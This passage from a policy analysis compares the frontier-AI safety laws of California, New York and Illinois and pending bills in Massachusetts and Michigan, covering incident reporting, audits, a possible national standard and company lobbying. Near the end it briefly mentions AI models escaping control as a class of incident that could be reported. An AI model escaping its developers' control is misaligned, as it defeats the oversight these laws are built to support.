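SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. If the military hired a developer to build a secret model and the contract forbade any disclosure to state officials, the developer would not have to report an incident involving that model to California. The New York and Illinois laws have no such exception, though federal secrecy laws might lead to the same result.

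### Two imagined federal laws

Suppose first that Congress requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, using the states' definition and their 24-hour emergency rule. The law requires nothing else and does not preempt state law.

California and New York could both designate this federal law, but Illinois could not, because the law requires no audits. Without the clauses that defer to federal rules, Maple would report each incident to five offices: one federal, one in California, one in New York and two in Illinois. With the clauses, it could skip California's office but would still send New York a copy of its federal report and report separately to both Illinois offices. If Congress chose a ten-day deadline instead, only California could designate the law, because New York requires a federal rule to be at least roughly as strict as its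 own.

Now suppose Congress adds a yearly outside audit of each large developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. Illinois could probably designate this second law, so Maple would need only one audit. It would send incident reports to just two offices, the Commerce Department and New York's.

Illinois's agency might still refuse to accept this imagined law as substantially equivalent to the Illinois act, because the law does not require a published safety framework, which is the act's central requirement. Even if Illinois accepted it, Maple would have to publish a framework and transparency reports for California and New York, because their clauses do not cover those duties. Both states would also still expect summaries of the risks from internal use. To remove that duplication, the two legislatures would have to broaden their clauses, or Congress would have to preempt their laws.

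The federal rule can be voluntary. All three clauses allow a guidance document that only "states" standards, so a state could designate voluntary federal guidance on incident reporting if it was strict enough. State law would then require a developer that opted in to follow the guidance. The voluntary framework from June 2026 probably would not qualify, because it covers government access to models before release, not incident reporting.

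## Whether the three laws work as a national standard

Until Congress passes a frontier AI law, the three state laws may partly take its place. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that they already amount to a "de facto national compliance standard", because their rules are so similar and developers offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. Akerman, another law firm, is more cautious, writing that Illinois's law "may become" the national baseline if no federal law appears.

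### Five conditions for a national standard

A de facto national standard is a rule that companies follow nationwide although no national law requires it. The claim is easier to check as five conditions:

1. Uniform content: the states require the same things.
2. Reach: people in states without such a law benefit too.
3. Uniform conduct: companies don't comply in some states and ignore the rule in others.
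4. Enforcement: officials penalize companies that break the rule.
5. Staying power: the rule lasts long enough for companies to plan around it.

The three laws nearly meet the condition of uniform content. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds "nearly identical" definitions, requirements and enforcement in all three. But each developer writes its own safety framework, so two companies can comply while doing very different safety work. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The index came out before any of the laws took effect, but none of the laws prescribes a test that the other four companies would now have to run.

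Whether the laws produce uniform conduct is harder to judge, because companies might have acted the same way without them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow". According to CSIS, 20 AI companies signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, more than a year before California's law. If every large developer publishes a framework in 2027, that won't prove that the state laws caused it. Companies adopting a new practice would be better evidence, and Illinois's compliance audit is the clearest example.

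### How one state's rule can spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, explained in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) how European Union rules come to govern companies' behavior worldwide without a treaty. A company that must follow a strict rule in one large market often finds it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere. Bradford gives five conditions for this to happen.

| Bradford's condition | Do the three states meet it? |
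|---|---|
| The market is too large for companies to abandon | Yes, with roughly 40% of the US AI market by lawmakers' estimate |
| Officials have the skill and resources to enforce the rule | Only partly |
| The rule is stricter than those elsewhere | Yes, mostly because other states have no comparable rule |
| Companies cannot escape by moving | Yes for models they sell, less clearly for models they use only internally |
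| Dividing the product or conduct by place is impossible or costly | Yes for public documents, no for filings |

Suppose Maple, the hypothetical San Francisco developer, wanted to follow its framework only where the law required it. It could block visitors from Ohio from reading the document, but it would gain nothing. Skipping the promised safety tests for Ohio would be hard, because customers there use the same model as customers in Illinois. Maple would have to build and maintain a separate, untested model for Ohio, even though it was already running the tests for Illinois.

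Publication also gives other states some power over Maple. Ohio has no frontier AI law, but like every state it has a law against deceptive business practices. If Maple claimed on its website that it had run a test it had skipped, Ohio's attorney general could try to bring a case under that law. Only the three states could enforce the framework duty itself.

Other duties are easy to confine to one state. Maple sends incident reports and summaries of internal risk to particular offices, and Ohio's officials won't see them unless another government shares them. Whistleblower protections probably depend on where an employee works.

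*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) compares the state laws to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many global companies chose to follow everywhere. Joseph Dunne, a research professor at George Washington University, expects developers to treat the strictest common standard the same way. This is plausible, but the GDPR is an imperfect precedent because companies can treat users' data differently from country to country. In 2018, for example, Facebook changed its terms so that the GDPR would not cover about 1.5 billion users outside Europe. A developer would find it much harder to divide a safety test by location.

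Bradford's argument also suggests that some stricter rules would spread less well than disclosure. A duty to test and report affects the whole country, but if a state banned the release of a model, the developer could withdraw it there and keep selling it elsewhere. The ban might then protect only that state. Meta similarly withheld a new model from the European Union in 2024 because of uncertainty over regulation.

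CSIS doubts that a Brussels effect explains why American and European rules for frontier AI look alike. It attributes the similarity to the same researchers, companies and civil society groups taking part in each debate at about the same time. This explanation is probably right, and it also applies within the United States, where CSIS says key state lawmakers coordinated their work. New York and Illinois legislators copied California's text, which is different from companies voluntarily extending a California practice to other states.

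### Enforcement so far

The claim that the three laws work as a national standard is weakest on enforcement. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force, and no state has announced a penalty under any of the three. The companies' current conduct is therefore evidence about the effect of California's law at most.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could change developers' behavior nationwide, because a company that lost would have to fix its test environments wherever they were. But the suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) interviews Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, who calls these arguments "novel" and "untested." Even if California wins, the case will show little about whether the shared frontier AI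 text is enforceable.

### Whether states should copy or strengthen the text

OpenAI wants states to copy one another's laws, an approach that Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls "reverse federalism". In the company's July 2026 statement, Lehane writes that a federal framework would be best but that states can get there "by passing laws that mirror one another". Congress could then adopt a text that several large states already use. He lists three core elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He says that going beyond them risks "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws.

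A POLITICO story reproduced by the advocacy group Encode describes the strategy as OpenAI's backup plan after the industry's push for friendly federal legislation stalled. According to Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site, OpenAI pressed Governor Hochul to align New York's bill with California's law and not to exceed it.

Anthropic wants each round of laws to do more than the last. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill a strong foundation but warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. It also said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests. A year later, Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that disclosure and companies' own reports were no longer enough to keep the strongest models safe.

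Each position suits the company that holds it. OpenAI would get predictable rules, while Anthropic already gives outside evaluators extensive access, so requiring that access might disrupt it less than its competitors. Both arguments still deserve consideration, but legislators should not treat a developer's support for a bill as a neutral judgment.

The governors present their laws as substitutes for federal action. Hochul said when she signed the RAISE Act that New York and California were creating a unified benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. When Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, he called on Congress to pass similar legislation. Akerman quotes Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, as saying "The states shouldn't be doing this," though he thought laws like Illinois's made federal action more likely.

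Critics of state regulation reply that each new law makes the problem of inconsistent rules worse. In his December 2025 executive order, President Trump blamed state laws for creating a patchwork that slows innovation. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, objected specifically to Illinois's audit, and Akerman quotes the group's chief executive calling the result "all liability and no standards". The complaint about inconsistency is weak against three laws with mostly the same text, though it would be stronger against ten laws with different thresholds, tests and auditors.

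Research institutions offer some support to both sides. AEI prefers mandated transparency to detailed rules, which supports a light text that many states can share. But rapid technical change makes any fixed text obsolete sooner, as the computing threshold shows. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", because its purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. If it produces that evidence, legislators will eventually have reasons to change the law.

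### What the Illinois audit reveals

Illinois departed from the shared text by requiring an annual audit, which California and New York left out. OpenAI still supported the bill, and in an opinion piece in the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, it praised the audit as "a more rigorous accountability requirement".

Lehane's July statement then listed audits among the core elements on which the three states had aligned, although only Illinois requires them. OpenAI had in effect raised its baseline to match the strictest state. Terms.Law reasonably takes OpenAI's and Anthropic's support as evidence that copying existing laws and strengthening them can lead to the same bill.

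The audit will also reach beyond Illinois. A developer runs a weapons test once before a national release, so an auditor cannot check only the Illinois part. The developer must also publish a redacted report on its website, so people in states that have not passed such a law, like Ohio, will get much of its benefit.

This can happen without companies planning a nationwide audit, and no leading developer appears to have announced one that goes beyond the Illinois requirement. None appears to have promised to continue the audits if a court struck down the Illinois law, or to give other states the unredacted reports. The practice may be national, but it depends on Illinois's statute and attorney general.

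Of the five conditions, the audit requirement does well on reach and uniform conduct but fails on uniform content. The duty to publish a safety framework does better on content, but it probably changes company behavior less, because most of the companies had already published one. A state can therefore have more effect nationwide by departing from the shared text than by copying it.

That is a problem for OpenAI's approach, because someone has to depart from the text before the others can converge on something better. It is also a problem for Anthropic's, because if each state adds a different duty and none copies the others, developers will accumulate obligations, but no two states will be able to enforce the same one.

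In the Clean Air Act, Congress let other states adopt California's vehicle emission standards but barred them from writing their own, so manufacturers faced at most two sets of standards, the federal one and California's. No federal law limits states to a common text for frontier AI, so they will converge on one only if persuaded to.

### Massachusetts and the split between the companies

The two companies' strategies conflicted openly in Massachusetts. That state's S. 2630 began close to the shared text. CSIS reports that the bill uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and the same casualty figure of 50, gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, and requires them only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

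The Massachusetts Senate then passed much stricter AI rules as part of an economic development package on 24 July 2026, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules would require leading developers to undergo independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. Reviewers would judge a model's dangers independently of the developer's own guidelines, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). The bill also includes a yearly compliance review similar to Illinois's audit. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

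The Massachusetts review would address a central weakness of the Illinois audit. Birch, the hypothetical developer that promised only to hold meetings and ran no biological tests, could receive a clean compliance report in Illinois. A Massachusetts reviewer could examine whether Birch's model would help someone make a weapon and publish the findings.

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wants states to follow Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* places Google on OpenAI's side.

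Fowler compares the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The comparison makes the Illinois audit sound more demanding than it is. A car inspector checks the brakes against the state's standard, while an Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a developer followed the safety plan it wrote for itself.

OpenAI also objects, more practically, that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could help defenders. A bad review would not allow the state to block a release, so any delay would have to come from preparing for the reviews or waiting for them. Six developers would need about 18 risk reviews a year on top of their six compliance audits, and the field already has few qualified people.

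A small state also has less power to impose a demanding rule on its own. Massachusetts has about 2% of the US population, so a developer's threat to withdraw a model would be more credible there than in California. The developer would still lose valuable customers among the state's universities and biotechnology companies. Governor Maura Healey, who is trying to attract AI companies, did not include the safeguards in her original economic plan.

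The Massachusetts proposal may not become law. The House passed its version of the package 148–2 without any frontier AI rules (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from both chambers began trying to reconcile the two versions on 30 July and had not finished by 3 December. The session ends on 5 January 2027, and unfinished bills do not carry over.

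### Other bills and California's next law

Michigan's HB 4668 differs from the shared text in other ways. It would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on computing over 12 months, and models that cost more than $5 million to develop. CSIS reports that it would require outside audits and impose duties on the auditors, who could face penalties. But it lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents, and it omits loss of control from its list of catastrophic risks. Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the bill, so interest in such laws is not limited to Democratic states.

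| Bill | Main departures from the shared text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | Spending thresholds, required audits, no required incident reports | Not passed; lapses when the two-year session ends this month |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Few | Not passed; lapses on 5 January 2027 |
| Massachusetts Senate's economic development package | Independent risk reviews every 120 days | In negotiation with the House; same deadline |
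| California AB 1 | Lower computing threshold, evaluators assigned by the state, emergency orders | Introduced 7 December |
| California SB 27 | Possible limits on computing for AI research | Introduced 7 December |

CSIS noticed that state bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions and grow more alike as they advance. It suggests that the final version of SB 53 created a "lock-in effect", and that Michigan's bill may follow the same path. The Massachusetts Senate's vote, a month after the period CSIS studied, went against this trend. But CSIS's argument is about what legislatures finally enact, so it would gain support if the negotiators removed the reviews. Illinois is the one clear exception so far, since its audit requirement survived and became stronger in some respects as the bill advanced.

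A bigger threat to the shared text is that California, which wrote it, may change its own law. The recommendations that the Governor of California published on 18 November call for baseline safety standards, mandatory independent oversight and power to order an emergency shutdown. Rubio-Licht reports that Newsom told reporters he saw them as a federal template. According to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, the recommendations would also allow a company that spends heavily on AI research to count as a large developer, whatever its revenue. *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026) quotes responses from AVERI and from Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who promised to start strengthening the law in January.

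AB 1 would put much of this into law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state would assign independent evaluators to large developers, which would avoid the conflict of interest in letting companies choose their own. The Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. An order to stop selling a model might affect only California, but a developer could not suspend training for one state alone.

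If AB 1 passes, New York and Illinois will have to decide whether to follow. OpenAI might not object to all of the bill, since the company asked California in August to widen SB 53. Forkast, a news site, reports that Lehane presented OpenAI's support for further California mandates as reverse federalism too. OpenAI therefore seems willing to accept some stricter rules if California adopts them first and other states copy them, whereas Massachusetts would have tightened the rules without waiting for California.

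The shared text may therefore not last as long as the practices it encouraged. California could replace it, New York's AI office can add reporting duties by rule, and Congress could override all three laws. Developers would probably keep publishing frameworks under any likely replacement, because nearly every proposal starts with one.

### What a fourth state's law would add

If Massachusetts had passed S. 2630 as CSIS describes it, the law would have covered almost exactly the same companies as the laws in California, New York and Illinois, because the thresholds are the same and the leading developers sell to customers in all four states. Massachusetts residents can already read the frameworks and transparency reports on the companies' websites.

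A fourth state with a similar law would add another attorney general who could enforce it. If each state independently had a 10% chance of penalizing a particular violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27% with three states and 34% with four. The real gain would probably be smaller, because every attorney general would face the same obstacles, such as redacted reports and missing test records. A well-staffed office with power to demand unredacted audit reports would improve enforcement more than several offices without that power.

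Another copy would also help if a court struck down New York's law because of its wording or its effect on other states, since an Illinois or Massachusetts law might survive. It would not protect against the most important risk, federal preemption, because a federal law that preempted one copy would usually preempt all of them. More states with copies might make Congress less willing to preempt them or, as Lehane hopes, more willing to adopt their text.

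A fourth state could do more by addressing something the others left out. It could lower the computing threshold, require reports of escapes that injure nobody, or give officials the full audit report. Each change would cover conduct that no state now regulates, and the first two could affect how companies handle models across the country. To limit the extra burden, a legislature could keep the shared definitions, accept the Illinois audit where the requirements overlap, and change only the rule it wanted to improve.
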